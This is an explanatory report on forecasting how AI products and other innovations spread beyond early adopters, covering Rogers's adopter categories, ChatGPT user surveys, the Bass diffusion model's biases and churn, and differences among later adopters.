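# Forecasting the Adoption of AI Products Beyond Early Adopters

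## What does an adoption forecast predict, and who are the early adopters?

An adoption forecast is an estimate of how many people will take up a new product and how fast. Companies use these forecasts to decide how much to build and what to charge. Forecasters usually have to work early, typically when the product has been on sale for two or three years. The company has good records of the people who have bought or tried it, and the forecaster must use them to predict how many other people will use it, how much, and at what price. The early adopters may have been richer or more curious than average, or had jobs where the product happened to help. Because the forecaster is reasoning from one group of people to a different one, they need to be exact about what the forecast covers and who the first group was.

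### Quantities that forecasts mix up

In most surveys of AI, adoption loosely means a person's first use or purchase of a product. Penetration is the share of a population that has adopted it. An active user is someone who used the product within a stated period, usually a week or a month. Intensity of use is how much each active user does with the product, for example messages per day. Paying users can be a small minority if the product has a free version.

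*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard textbook on how new ideas and products spread, uses a stricter definition. It defines adoption as a decision to make full use of a new thing because it seems the best choice available, and it calls a later decision to give it up "discontinuance". Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never went back still counts as an adopter in the loose sense. So the number of people who have ever used a product hardly ever falls, while the number of active users can fall at any time.

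These measures differ widely. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of American adults say they ever use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reported from the same survey that 24 percent use one daily and 4 percent almost constantly. The wording of the question can also change the result. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and a third of adults said they had. In 2026 it counted people who say they ever use one. Someone who had tried a chatbot and given up would say yes to the old question but might say no to the new one, so the rise from a third to about half may understate the growth.

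Estimates of active use need particular care because outsiders often have to rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that 30 percent of the US population used ChatGPT weekly about two and a half years after its release. It multiplied the worldwide number of weekly users by the American share of visits to the website. Yet Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) found that only 34 percent of US adults had ever used it by 2025. If both figures were right, nearly nine in ten Americans who had ever tried ChatGPT would have been using it every week, which is hard to believe even though the populations and dates do not match exactly. A likely explanation is that Americans visit more often than other users, in which case their share of visits overstates their share of users.

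A forecast can be right about one of these quantities and badly wrong about another. By Epoch AI's figures, ChatGPT had about 110 million users in January 2024, of whom 6 million paid. A forecaster who correctly predicted then that the total would reach 500 million by April 2025, but assumed that the paying share would stay at about 5.5 percent, would have expected 27 million subscribers. The actual number was 20 million, so at a fixed price the forecast of subscription revenue would have been more than a third too high.

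The same forecaster could have erred in the opposite direction by underestimating intensity of use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in October 2024 that the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) processed by the company's systems had grown fiftyfold since November 2023. Over the same period, the number of ChatGPT users grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Epoch AI concluded that tokens per user may have grown as much as twentyfold. This estimate is rough, and a poor guide to what an ordinary ChatGPT user did, because Altman's figure includes use by outside developers and he did not say whether it covered input, output, or both. Still, anyone who forecast the number of users correctly but assumed constant use per person would have planned for less than a tenth of the text that OpenAI's systems processed.

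### Rogers's categories

Most discussions of early adopters go back to a scheme that Rogers proposed in 1962, which groups people by when they adopted a product. Plotting the number of new adopters each year often gives something close to a bell curve, and plotting the running total gives an S-shaped curve. Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, divides the bell curve using the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the adoption dates spread around their average. Innovators, the first 2.5 percent, adopted more than two standard deviations before the average date. Early adopters, the next 13.5 percent, adopted between two and one standard deviations before it. The early majority (34 percent) adopted within one standard deviation before the average date, the late majority (34 percent) within one standard deviation after it, and the laggards (16 percent) later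 still.

Suppose people buy a product ten years after launch on average, with a standard deviation of four years. Innovators are then those who buy in the first two years, early adopters buy between years two and six, and laggards buy after year fourteen. But nobody knows the average or the standard deviation until adoption has nearly finished. Suppose a forecaster sees four million buyers at the end of year three. On this curve, they are about 4 percent of an eventual 100 million, and all of them are innovators or early adopters. The same sales records would also fit a product that only ten million people will ever buy, in which case the four million are 40 percent of the total and most of the early majority have already bought.

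According to Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories*, the percentages are also shares of the people who eventually adopt, not of everyone in the market. Even a gadget that only one household in a hundred ever buys has innovators, majorities and laggards. So reaching 16 percent of the population does not show that the early adopters have all adopted and the majority is next.

Rogers acknowledged that innovativeness, his word for how early a person adopts relative to others, is continuous, with no pronounced breaks. He compared the cut-offs between adopter categories to the division of society into upper, middle and lower classes. Because he measured innovativeness by the date of adoption, calling innovators innovative does not explain why they adopt early.

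The sizes of the groups are also a convention. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that Rogers gave no empirical or analytical reason why the groups should be the same size for every product. They recalculated the sizes for eleven household goods with the Bass model, a forecasting formula in which people adopt partly independently and partly because others have. Innovators ranged from 0.2 percent of buyers for electric refrigerators to 2.9 percent for steam irons, and laggards from 21 to 24 percent, rather than Rogers's 16 percent.

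Despite this, many researchers treat the categories as types of people whom they can identify in advance. Lund (2025), in an article also called *Diffusion of Innovations*, described a common method in which researchers ask people whether they are usually among the first to use a new technology, score the answers, and call everyone above a certain score an innovator. Respondents tend to overrate themselves, and in studies of students and university staff, innovators and early adopters often outnumber the early and late majorities. Researchers can instead assign respondents to categories in Rogers's proportions, but Lund pointed out that a person who scores as a clear innovator can then end up in the early majority because other respondents scored higher.

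Across a large body of studies, Rogers found that earlier adopters tended to have more education than later ones, and about two-thirds of the studies that looked at social status found that earlier adopters had higher status. These are averages over many products and may not hold for the next one. About half of 228 studies on age found no relationship, and the rest found older early adopters more often than younger ones. ChatGPT's early users tended to be younger. Pew Research Center found that in 2023 a third of American adults under 30 had used it, compared with 4 percent of those aged 65 and over.

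### The first users of ChatGPT

The closest look at those first users comes from *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026), which reports a survey from April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers recruited 1,000 people who said they could program, using Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of these, 56.5 percent used ChatGPT at least once a month, 19.9 percent had tried it but used it less often, and 23.6 percent had never used it or never heard of it. A week later the researchers invited the monthly users back, and 344 remained after incomplete and careless answers were discarded.

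They asked these 344 people about 20 topics, including usefulness, trust, enjoyment and privacy, and reduced the answers to six dimensions. They then used a clustering method to sort people with similar answers into groups, settling on four. The AI Enthusiasts liked nearly everything about ChatGPT, trusted it more than the others did, and were the only group with a strong sense of dealing with something like a person. The Naïve Pragmatists found it useful and convenient and hardly worried about privacy. The Cautious Adopters, the largest group, saw moderate benefits and worried a lot. The Reserved Explorers saw little use in it for their work and would not have missed it.

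| Type | Share of the 344 | Used it more than once a week | Usefulness for their job (1 to 7) | Privacy concern (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Enthusiasts | 25.6% | 71.6% | 5.96 | 4.51 |
| Naïve Pragmatists | 20.6% | 59.2% | 5.62 | 2.21 |
| Cautious Adopters | 35.5% | 42.6% | 4.90 | 4.78 |
| Reserved Explorers | 18.3% | 33.3% | 3.70 | 4.33 |

The less useful people found ChatGPT for their jobs, the less often they used it. Privacy concern did not follow this pattern. According to the press release for *Beyond the hype* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026), three of the four groups had serious privacy worries but used the tool anyway, and 70 percent of non-users in 2025 named data protection as a primary concern. If users and non-users share this worry, it probably cannot explain by itself why only one group uses the product.

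The survey's most useful result for a forecaster may be that early users already varied in enthusiasm, with more than half belonging to the two lukewarm groups. A forecast that assumes all first users are enthusiasts and everyone after them is less keen would therefore be mistaken. The groups did not differ significantly by age, sex or employment, so a company could not have identified its Reserved Explorers from the details on a registration form.

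The number four deserves less weight, because the statistical test the researchers used to compare different numbers of groups favoured nine. They chose four partly because a second measure supported it and partly because four types are easier to interpret and act on.

The sample is a larger limitation because it contains only people who said they could program, took paid surveys and still used ChatGPT every month. Two-thirds were 25 or younger, 64.5 percent were men and 88 percent lived in Europe. Gerling and colleagues argued that this matches the early user base rather well, which may be true for age and sex, but they conceded that the programming requirement could have distorted the mix of types. About 76 percent of the first-stage pool had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of American adults in Pew's 2023 survey. The researchers also left out the 199 people who had tried ChatGPT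 but did not use it monthly, about a quarter of everyone in the pool who had ever used it. A forecaster would most like to hear from these people because they show what happens when the product reaches someone it does not quite suit.

### More, less, or something else

Later adopters may want the product more or less than early adopters did, or they may want it for a different purpose.

Personal computers are an example of a product that later buyers wanted less. Mahajan and colleagues took survey answers from 834 computer owners who subscribed to computer magazines in 1988 and grouped them by when they had bought their first machine. The earliest buyers used an average of 4.6 of ten types of software, and the latest used 2.5. The latest buyers also spent fewer hours a week at the computer, and 10 percent of them often advised others on what to buy, compared with 44 percent of the earliest.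 The drop was probably steeper in the general population, since everyone in the survey read computer magazines. But the earliest buyers had owned a computer for up to ten years and the latest for perhaps one, so part of the gap may reflect experience that the latest buyers would gain in time. The fall in ChatGPT's paying share, from about 5.5 to 4 percent, fits the same pattern, but it could also mean that the free version had become good enough for more people.

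Adoption for a different purpose is harder to foresee. Rogers described a two-year campaign to persuade the housewives of Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water. One woman already boiled hers because she was ill, and local custom held that only the ill should drink boiled water. Another, whose family had come from the highlands a generation earlier and who was still an outsider, started boiling hers because she feared the diseases of the lowlands and trusted the health worker. Both count as adopters, but a forecaster who knew only the first woman would have set the market potential, the total number of people who will ever adopt, at the number of sick people in the village. The second woman's reason could have applied to every household, although the campaign persuaded only eleven households.

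Rogers's scheme has little room for this. According to Open University course material, critics say it reduces the spread of a product to a choice of whether to adopt something that stays much the same. Later editions of his book do briefly discuss "re-invention", in which users change the product themselves.

When later users want the same thing in smaller amounts, the decline often starts among the first users, as it did between the earliest and latest computer buyers. A forecaster can compare users by the date they joined and project the decline forward. A forecast that ignores it will be too high. Early records show little or no sign of a new use, because the people who will want it have not joined yet, so a forecast that misses it will usually be too low.

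## How does the Bass model forecast adoption, and why does it tend to set the ceiling too low?

The Bass model is the best-known way to forecast adoption from records of first purchases, and Mahajan and colleagues used it to recalculate the sizes of Rogers's groups. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on the sales histories of eleven household goods and then used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. He counted only first purchases and assumed that when a person buys depends on how many people have already bought. Marketers have since applied the model far beyond household goods. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists medical devices, mobile phone services and educational technology among its uses.

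### The equation

The model consists of one equation:

new adopters per year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have adopted so far, and m is the market potential, the number who will ever adopt. The first bracket is the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so, and the second is the number of those people. The rate is the sum of the coefficient of innovation, p, which doesn't depend on how many others have adopted, and an imitation term, q × Y/m, which grows in proportion to the share of the market potential that has already adopted.

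Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. At launch, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3 percent a year. The rate rises to 6.8 percent once a tenth of the eventual adopters have adopted, and to 22 percent once half have. Yearly adoption climbs until the shrinking number of people left to adopt outweighs the rising rate, and then it falls. If q is smaller than p, adoption is highest at launch and declines from there.

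Solving the equation from zero adopters at launch gives the total after t years:

Y(t) = m × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Cumulative adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Yearly adoption peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p+q), at a rate of m(p+q)²/(4q). With the values above and a market potential of 10 million households, the peak comes after about 6.2 years, when 1.1 million households (11 percent of m) are buying each year and 4.6 million (46 percent) have already bought. About a fifth of all the households buy through the p term, some of them years after launch, so Bass's innovators are not the same group as Rogers's, who are the first 2.5 percent to adopt.

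The timing depends heavily on p and q. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of online notes on marketing research, gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so the example's p is at the fast end of that range. With the notes' averages for developed countries (p = 0.001 and q = 0.51), the peak would come after about 12 years.

When sales peak, fewer than half of the eventual adopters have adopted, though the share is close to half when q is much larger than p. In that case, a forecaster who can identify the peak can roughly estimate the ceiling by doubling the number of adopters at that point. The sales curve is also symmetric around its peak, so sales fall at the same rate as they rose.

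### Estimating p, q and m

Multiplying out the two brackets gives a form that suits sales records:

new adopters per year = pm + (q − p) × Y − (q/m) × Y²

Bass regressed each year's sales on the running total and its square, then used the three coefficients to solve for p, q and m. This method is quick, but Langrené and colleagues report that it tends to underestimate q. Many researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which searches directly for the p, q and m whose curve best fits the data. Others use maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed sales most probable, or Bayesian methods, which start from a prior guess and revise it as sales come in. According to Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn's *The Bass Model*, nonlinear regression needs at least four observations. That minimum lets the software return estimates but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

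The ceiling, m, is hard to estimate from early sales. Those sales depend on pm, the number of people who buy independently each year, and on q − p, which sets how fast sales grow. These two quantities aren't enough to work out m, because a large market with a low p can start exactly like a small one with a high p. The ceiling appears separately only in the last term, which is tiny while Y is small. In the example, after one year that term takes about 5,000 off a sales rate of 420,000 a year.

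The table shows how little this helps. Product A is the example above, and Product B has a market twice as large, half the p and a slightly lower q.

| Years since launch | Product A, ceiling 10 million (adopters, millions) | Product B, ceiling 20 million (adopters, millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 3.31 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 6.52 | 8.38 |
| 15 | 9.72 | 18.14 |

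The totals differ by less than 1 percent for three years, so a company choosing the size of a factory in year three could not realistically tell from its sales which product it was selling.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, calculated how much of this difficulty no statistical method can remove. They treated each adoption as arriving after a random wait and assumed the forecaster already knew q and the initial rate of independent adoption. Even then, any unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, needs to see on the order of m to the power of two-thirds adopters to estimate m accurately from the waiting times alone. When nearly all adoption comes from imitation, that point arrives about two-thirds of the way to the peak. Estimates of q become accurate much sooner.

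This is a minimum, and many products will need more. For Product A it is roughly 46,000 adopters, which the company would reach within about two months. But the calculation includes only the noise from the timing of individual purchases. After three years the two products in the table differ by about 6,000 sales in 1.5 million, and a late shipment or a holiday discount could easily hide that difference.

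Baek and colleagues also tested the idea on real data by fitting the Bass model to counts of Amazon reviews, a stand-in for purchases. The error in the estimated ceiling shrank at about the rate the theory predicts. They also fitted a closely related epidemic model to American flu seasons. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of its height were off by more than 50 percent. When the researchers gave the model the true population size, almost 90 percent of the forecasts were within 50 percent of the actual height.

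Some researchers blamed unstable estimates on the fitting methods and proposed better ones. Langrené and colleagues cite 2004 work that obtained unbiased estimates from pre-peak data with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of values and keeps improving the best. A better search keeps the software from settling on a poor fit when a better one exists, but it cannot help choose between two very different ceilings that fit equally well.

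*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted several models to 33 quarters of data on home solar adoption and forecast the next five. The Bass model's forecasts were off by 47 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for the best model, which represents each household's choice of when to buy. The paper attributes the Bass model's poor result to the early stage of adoption, when the data did not yet have an S shape. The 47 percent is an average of absolute errors, so it does not show whether the Bass forecasts were too high or too low.

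### Why the ceiling comes out low

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that estimates of m from early data tend to be too low, not just imprecise. They began with two patterns that recurred in published studies. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data, and the estimate of q tended to fall as researchers added later years.

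Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations by nonlinear least squares and tracked how the estimates changed as they added observations. On average, each 10 percent rise in observed penetration was associated with a rise of about 5 percent in the estimated market ceiling (m), a fall of about 10 percent in the imitation coefficient (q) and a rise of about 15 percent in the innovation coefficient (p). A forecaster who estimates a market of 6 million after seeing 4 million adopters would typically raise the estimate to 6.3 million when the total reaches 4.4 million. At that pace, the estimate would be about 8.5 million by the time 8 million people had adopted, only a little above the latest total.

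The bias arises even when people adopt exactly as the Bass model assumes. Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial data from the model, added noise and fitted the model to the result, and the estimates drifted about as much as they had with real data. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer observations, and when the data were more right-censored, meaning that they stopped further below the true ceiling. In conditions like those of real marketing studies, the estimates of m and p could each be 20 percent too low and the estimate of q 30 percent too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data vary too little to estimate m, p and q separately.

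Errors of that size distort the later years of the forecast more than the peak. Applied to Product A, they give a market of 8 million, a p of 0.024 and a q of 0.49. The forecast then puts the peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with sales of 1.09 million households a year instead of 1.11 million. Both are close enough for most purposes, which may help explain why Bass could report good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales from historical data. By the end of year six, 4.4 million households have bought, and the biased forecast leaves 3.6 million still to come, when the true number is 5.6 million. The 20 percent error in the ceiling therefore makes the forecast of remaining sales more than a third too low.

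Van den Bulte and Lilien allowed that the drift could have causes besides bias. A growing population, falling prices or differences between buyers could also push the estimate of m up over time if the model ignores them. When they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the extra parameters made the estimates drift more. They considered the problem large enough to make long-term use of Bass-type models problematic.

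### When the ceiling comes out high

The bias can also run the other way, depending on the skew of the data. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used a more general model that includes the Bass model as a special case. Its extra parameter lets the curve skew to either side and reflects how much people differ in their readiness to buy. They studied simulated data and twelve real data sets. When the data were more right-skewed than the Bass curve, which they read as a sign of a more varied population, the estimates of p and the ceiling fell as they added data, and q rose. When the data were more left-skewed, p and the ceiling rose and q fell.

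"Right skew" here seems to mean a curve whose bulk lies to the right, with a slow build-up and a late peak, rather than the usual long tail on the right. The estimates in Bemmaor and Lee's appendix broadly fit that reading. For air conditioners, sales peaked in year 31, and the estimated ceiling fell from 28.6 percent of the population to 22.5 percent as the data grew from 32 years to 35. For CT scanners, with half-yearly data, sales peaked in the ninth period and then tailed off slowly, and the estimated ceiling rose from 29.5 to 40.9 percent as the data grew from 11 periods to 18.

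The Bass model assumes that sales fall at the same rate they rose. When sales fall more slowly than that, the model predicts that adoption will finish too soon and sets the ceiling too low. It sets the ceiling too high when sales fall faster than they rose.

The estimated ceiling rose for seven of the twelve products and fell for five between the shortest and longest data series. The two largest rises were for CT scanners (39 percent) and clothes dryers (21 percent), and the two largest falls were for air conditioners (21 percent) and ultrasound machines (20 percent). Even the shortest series for each product extends past its sales peak, so the estimates were still changing when, in theory, they should have settled.

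This qualifies the earlier finding but does not overturn it. When Bemmaor and Lee fitted the same model they had used to simulate the data, the estimated ceiling rose as they added observations, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had also found. So right censoring lowers the estimate, and the skew of the curve can add to that bias or more than offset it. Variety among buyers does not by itself make a forecast too low, since the early ceilings in this study were too high for the more varied populations. Buyers in the study varied only in how soon they were inclined to buy, unlike in models that give separate groups their own curves.

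Knowing that the Bass model tends to set the ceiling too low does not help much with long-range forecasts. On the real data, Bemmaor and Lee's flexible model had a lower average absolute error than the Bass model one period ahead (4.65 against 5.05) but a higher one three periods ahead (7.51 against 6.43). These averages mix products measured on different scales, and the CT scanners strongly affect them. Still, the result agrees with what Van den Bulte and Lilien found when they added parameters.

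The more promising remedy is to estimate m without the sales data. Lilien and colleagues recommend using a separate source, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and fitting only p and q to sales. Baek and colleagues took a similar approach to Covid-19 in the spring of 2020. They estimated the ceiling in American regions where infections had already peaked, then used the results to set it for similar regions where they had not yet peaked. Their forecasts made well ahead of the target date were much better than those from fitting each region's data alone. A product forecaster could likewise estimate m from countries or earlier products where adoption is further along, but this works only if they are similar enough. Surveys are limited because people can only report their intentions for the product as they know it.

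### What the model leaves out for a subscription or free service

Bass designed his model for goods that people buy once and keep. A subscription or free service breaks at least three of the model's assumptions, because the price can change, the product keeps improving, and people can leave.

In 1994, Bass and two colleagues accounted for price by multiplying the adoption rate by a factor that depends on percentage changes in price and advertising. If each 1 percent cut in price speeds adoption by 2 percent, a 20 percent cut raises that year's adoption by 40 percent. If the price stays at the new level the following year, the factor returns to one, and the ceiling never changes. A fixed ceiling may suit a television that a household would have bought eventually anyway, but it suits a free version of a product badly, because many of the people who adopt the free version would never have paid.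 Lilien and colleagues note that other versions of the model let the ceiling, m, depend on price, but this adds another quantity to estimate.

The ceiling can also change as a product improves. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1987 extension of the model for successive generations of a product, in which each generation brings in additional adopters and takes over some of the previous generation's. The extension needs a launch date and a sales count for each generation, which an online service that changes every few months under the same name doesn't have. If the improvements win over people who would have refused the original, the estimate of m will rise as new data arrive, but it will also rise if the true ceiling is fixed and the first estimates were too low. A forecaster cannot tell which is happening from sales data alone.

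The effect of people leaving is easier to measure. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, changed the equation so that it tracks current users, N, and lets a fixed share of them, δ, leave each year:

net new users per year = (p + q(1 − δ) × N/m) × (m − N) − δN

People who leave go back into the pool of potential users and may rejoin. Only those who stay encourage others to join, which is why q is multiplied by 1 − δ. The number of users stops growing when as many people leave as join, at a level below m:

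m′ = m × (b + √(b² + 4pq(1 − δ))) / (2q(1 − δ)), where b = q(1 − δ) − p − δ

If 10 percent of Product A's users left each year, the service would level off at about 7.4 million users, although the market potential is still 10 million.

The curve of current users has the same mathematical form as an ordinary Bass curve with a lower m, a lower q and a higher p. A forecaster who ignores customers who leave will therefore get a good fit, with no sign that the estimated m, p and q differ from the true values. Libai and colleagues measured the effect for three American services, using departure rates from industry data and from their own analysis of mobile phone companies.

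| Service | Period | Share leaving each year | m from the ordinary Bass model (millions) | m allowing for leavers (millions) | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phones | 1984–2004 | 8% | 209.1 | 254.8 | 18% |
| Cable television | 1961–2004 | 16.5% | 74.7 | 144.9 | 48% |
| Online banking | 1994–2003 | 16% | 42.9 | 55.3 | 22% |

On average, the ordinary model underestimated m by 30 percent and q by 39 percent, and overestimated p by 46 percent. Right censoring also lowers the estimate of m, but it makes q too high and p too low. For a young service that many customers leave, both effects therefore lower the estimate of market size, while the estimates of p and q could be too high or too low.

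The estimate of 144.9 million cable subscribers is somewhat doubtful because the United States had only about 110 million households at the time. The ordinary model's lower estimate is more plausible. The 16.5 percent industry attrition rate may include customers who moved or changed provider but kept cable. If so, the model that accounts for attrition counts too many people as leaving and overcorrects. The other two results are more believable, and they put the shortfall at around a fifth.

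The lower figure, m′, is the right one for a company that wants to know how many subscribers it will end up with if the rate of leaving stays the same. It is too low as an estimate of how many people might ever try the service, and it goes out of date when that rate changes. Libai and colleagues calculated that cutting the rate in online banking from 16 to 5 percent would add about 8.9 million subscribers. A forecaster who fits the model to everyone who has ever signed up, and then reads the ceiling as the number of regular users, gets a figure that is too high.

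The model also assumes that former users are as easy to win over as people who have never tried the service. Libai and colleagues proposed a version for competing firms that separates the two groups, but it was hard to use. In simulations with 4 percent noise, it recovered fewer than three-quarters of the true values. Subscriber counts of ordinary quality are therefore unlikely to show how readily people return to a service that disappointed them.

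## Why might later adopters behave differently from early ones?

Later adopters may have less money than early ones, want the product for something else, think less of it, or know nobody who uses it. The Bass model leaves out these differences. It assumes that in any given year, a programmer and a retired farmer who both lack the product are equally likely to buy it. Each of these differences can distort a forecast based on early users, and the forecast may end up too high or too low.

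### Two groups in one sales record

Suppose two segments adopt a product, each following its own Bass curve, and people imitate only members of their own segment. Segment A has a market potential of 30 million, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. Segment B has a market potential of 50 million and the same q, but its p is 0.005, so its members are a tenth as likely as Segment A's to adopt without imitating others.

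| Years since launch | Segment A (adopters, millions) | Segment B (adopters, millions) | Total (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 21.1 | 8.2 | 29.3 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 17.8 | 44.2 |
| 10 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 59.0 |
| 15 | 29.9 | 47.5 | 77.4 |

At year two, 85 percent of adopters belong to A. A company that surveys its users then will mostly hear from A, and if it counts the people like them, it will find 30 million. By year six, 29.3 million people have adopted, so the company would conclude that the market is full, even though 9 million people in A and 42 million in B have yet to adopt.

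The sales record at year four would give the company no cause for suspicion, but the record at year six should, because more than 7 million people a year are still joining. The company could never tell from the total that there are two groups, because new adoption climbs smoothly to a single peak of about 7.7 million a year around year eight, much as it would for one population.

The company could also overestimate total use with the same two segments. Suppose it correctly predicts 59 million adopters at year ten but assumes they all use the product as much as people in A do. If each person in B uses it a third as much, total use will be about a third lower than planned.

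### Income and price

Differences in income are the simplest reason people adopt at different times. Suppose household incomes follow a bell curve with an average of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and every household buys a gadget as soon as it costs less than 1 percent of a year's income. The gadget starts at $900 and gets $100 cheaper each year. At launch about 2 percent of households buy it. After two years 16 percent have it, after four years 50 percent, after six years 84 percent and after eight years 98 percent. Adoption follows an S-curve even though households don't influence one another.

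A forecaster who fitted the Bass model to these sales would estimate a large q and conclude that buyers were imitating each other. The forecaster would then expect adoption to keep rising as each new owner persuaded others. But if the maker stops cutting the price at $500, adoption stops at 50 percent, and the forecast would be roughly double the actual level. A sudden cut to $100 in year two would produce the opposite error, because nearly everyone would buy at once while the forecaster expected a gradual climb.

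S-curves could come from social contagion, meaning that adopters influence others, or from differences in income. *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion* (Van den Bulte and Stremersch, 2004) looked for signs of both in published estimates of the Bass model. Across products and countries, it compared the ratio of q to p, which is higher when a curve has a slower start and a steeper middle. The ratio was higher where incomes were more unequal, as it should be if income differences drive the curve. If contagion drives it, the ratio should vary with national culture, because people in some cultures care more about what others do. It varied with all four cultural measures, in the expected direction for three. The ratio was also higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have a reason to wait and see what others choose.

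Both explanations therefore have some support, and we cannot tell from one product's sales data which applies to it. The evidence is indirect because it rests on correlations between countries that differ in many other ways. Right censoring also tends to raise q and lower p, which inflates the ratio of q to p. With the errors that Van den Bulte and Lilien considered typical of marketing studies, the ratio would be about 60 percent too high, so a short data series can look like strong contagion.

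If adoption spreads mainly by contagion, the number of current users is the best guide to next year's adoption. If it depends mainly on income, the forecaster needs to know the future price and the distribution of incomes among people who have not bought. In that case, early buyers' willingness to pay is a poor guide to everyone else's, and a forecast that applies it to everyone will overstate revenue.

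### What people stand to gain

Early adopters may get more out of a product than later ones, even at the same price, and this may be why they adopted early. The clearest measurement comes from an energy-saving programme. Opower, an American company, mails households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to cut it. Electric utilities pay for the reports, and almost all of them test the effect by sending reports to a random selection of households and not to the rest.

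*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) covers 111 trials of home energy reports, involving 8.6 million households. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 1.7 percent at the first ten sites and 1.31 percent across all 111. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, adjusting for household differences such as electric heating and house size. Both of his adjustment methods overestimated the savings, by 0.40 and 0.64 percentage points. For a national programme, an error of half a percentage point would overstate the first year's savings by $690 million.

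Opower's early sites were unusually responsive for several reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers cut their electricity use by more. Utilities also usually started with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save, before extending the programme to others. For-profit utilities mostly waited until the programme had worked elsewhere, and their customers responded less. Before Opower's programme, researchers had tried a similar idea by hanging notices on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The savings there were three to six times larger than at Opower's first ten sites.

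Allcott's predictions were wrong even after he adjusted them, although they drew on ten trials spread around the country, each with a proper control group, which most forecasters would consider enough. His forecasts for individual sites were unrelated to the results at those sites. Surveying early users and reweighting their answers to match the population by age or income could fail in the same way, because reweighting works only if early and later users of the same age and income behave alike.

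Utilities decided whether to join the programme, and their households received the reports unless they opted out, which only about 0.6 percent did in the first year. Because households didn't have to choose the reports as they would a consumer product, the results show how strongly people respond once they have the product but not how many would choose it. For a software company, the nearest equivalent is how intensively customers use the product as it spreads to new firms or countries. A forecast of this based on the first firms or countries would probably be too high.

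Early users are not always the people with the most to gain. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, studied hybrid maize in Kenya, where many farmers did not use hybrid seed and fertiliser even though field trials had shown that they could raise yields and profits by 40 to 100 percent. She followed a representative panel of maize-growing households from 1996 to 2004. At least 30 percent of them switched into or out of hybrid seed between one survey and the next, which helped her estimate how much each kind of farmer gained from it.

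The average gain was 60 percent, before counting the cost of getting the seed. A fairly large group of farmers had high gains and planted hybrid seed every time. Another group gained almost nothing after costs and moved in and out of using it. A third, small group had the highest estimated gains, about 150 percent, but never used hybrid seed because they lived far from the shops that sold seed and fertiliser, and getting supplies cost them too much.

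A forecaster who interviewed only the regular users and assumed everyone would gain as much would overestimate demand from the farmers who gained almost nothing. The forecaster would also overlook the remote farmers, who might become enthusiastic users if a shop opened nearby. Which error is larger depends on whether distribution improves, and the forecaster could not learn that from interviews with current users.

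Nobody observed what the remote farmers would have harvested with hybrid seed, so Suri's estimates for them come from a statistical model and are less certain than her others. Her finding that use showed no sustained increase is also open to question, because survey data in *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* show adoption rising. Bird (2020), in *Filling a niche*, also emphasizes supply, pointing to a shortage of improved varieties suited to African conditions. A new shop would not fix that, because the problem would be with the product itself.

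About 90 percent of the households in Suri's sample had used hybrid maize at some time, which counts as adoption under the loose definition. On average, they had first used it 19 years earlier. Unlike most users of a new product, they knew well what the seed could do, and their choices mostly reflected costs and gains.

### What people believe about the product

People who underestimate a product may not use it, even if it would suit them better than it suits current users. In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate people's beliefs about ChatGPT from how well it suited them. They obtained browsing records for 11,752 Americans from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the end of May 2023. Of these, 1,386 had used ChatGPT, and the analysis covers the 1,344 who had used it at least twice.

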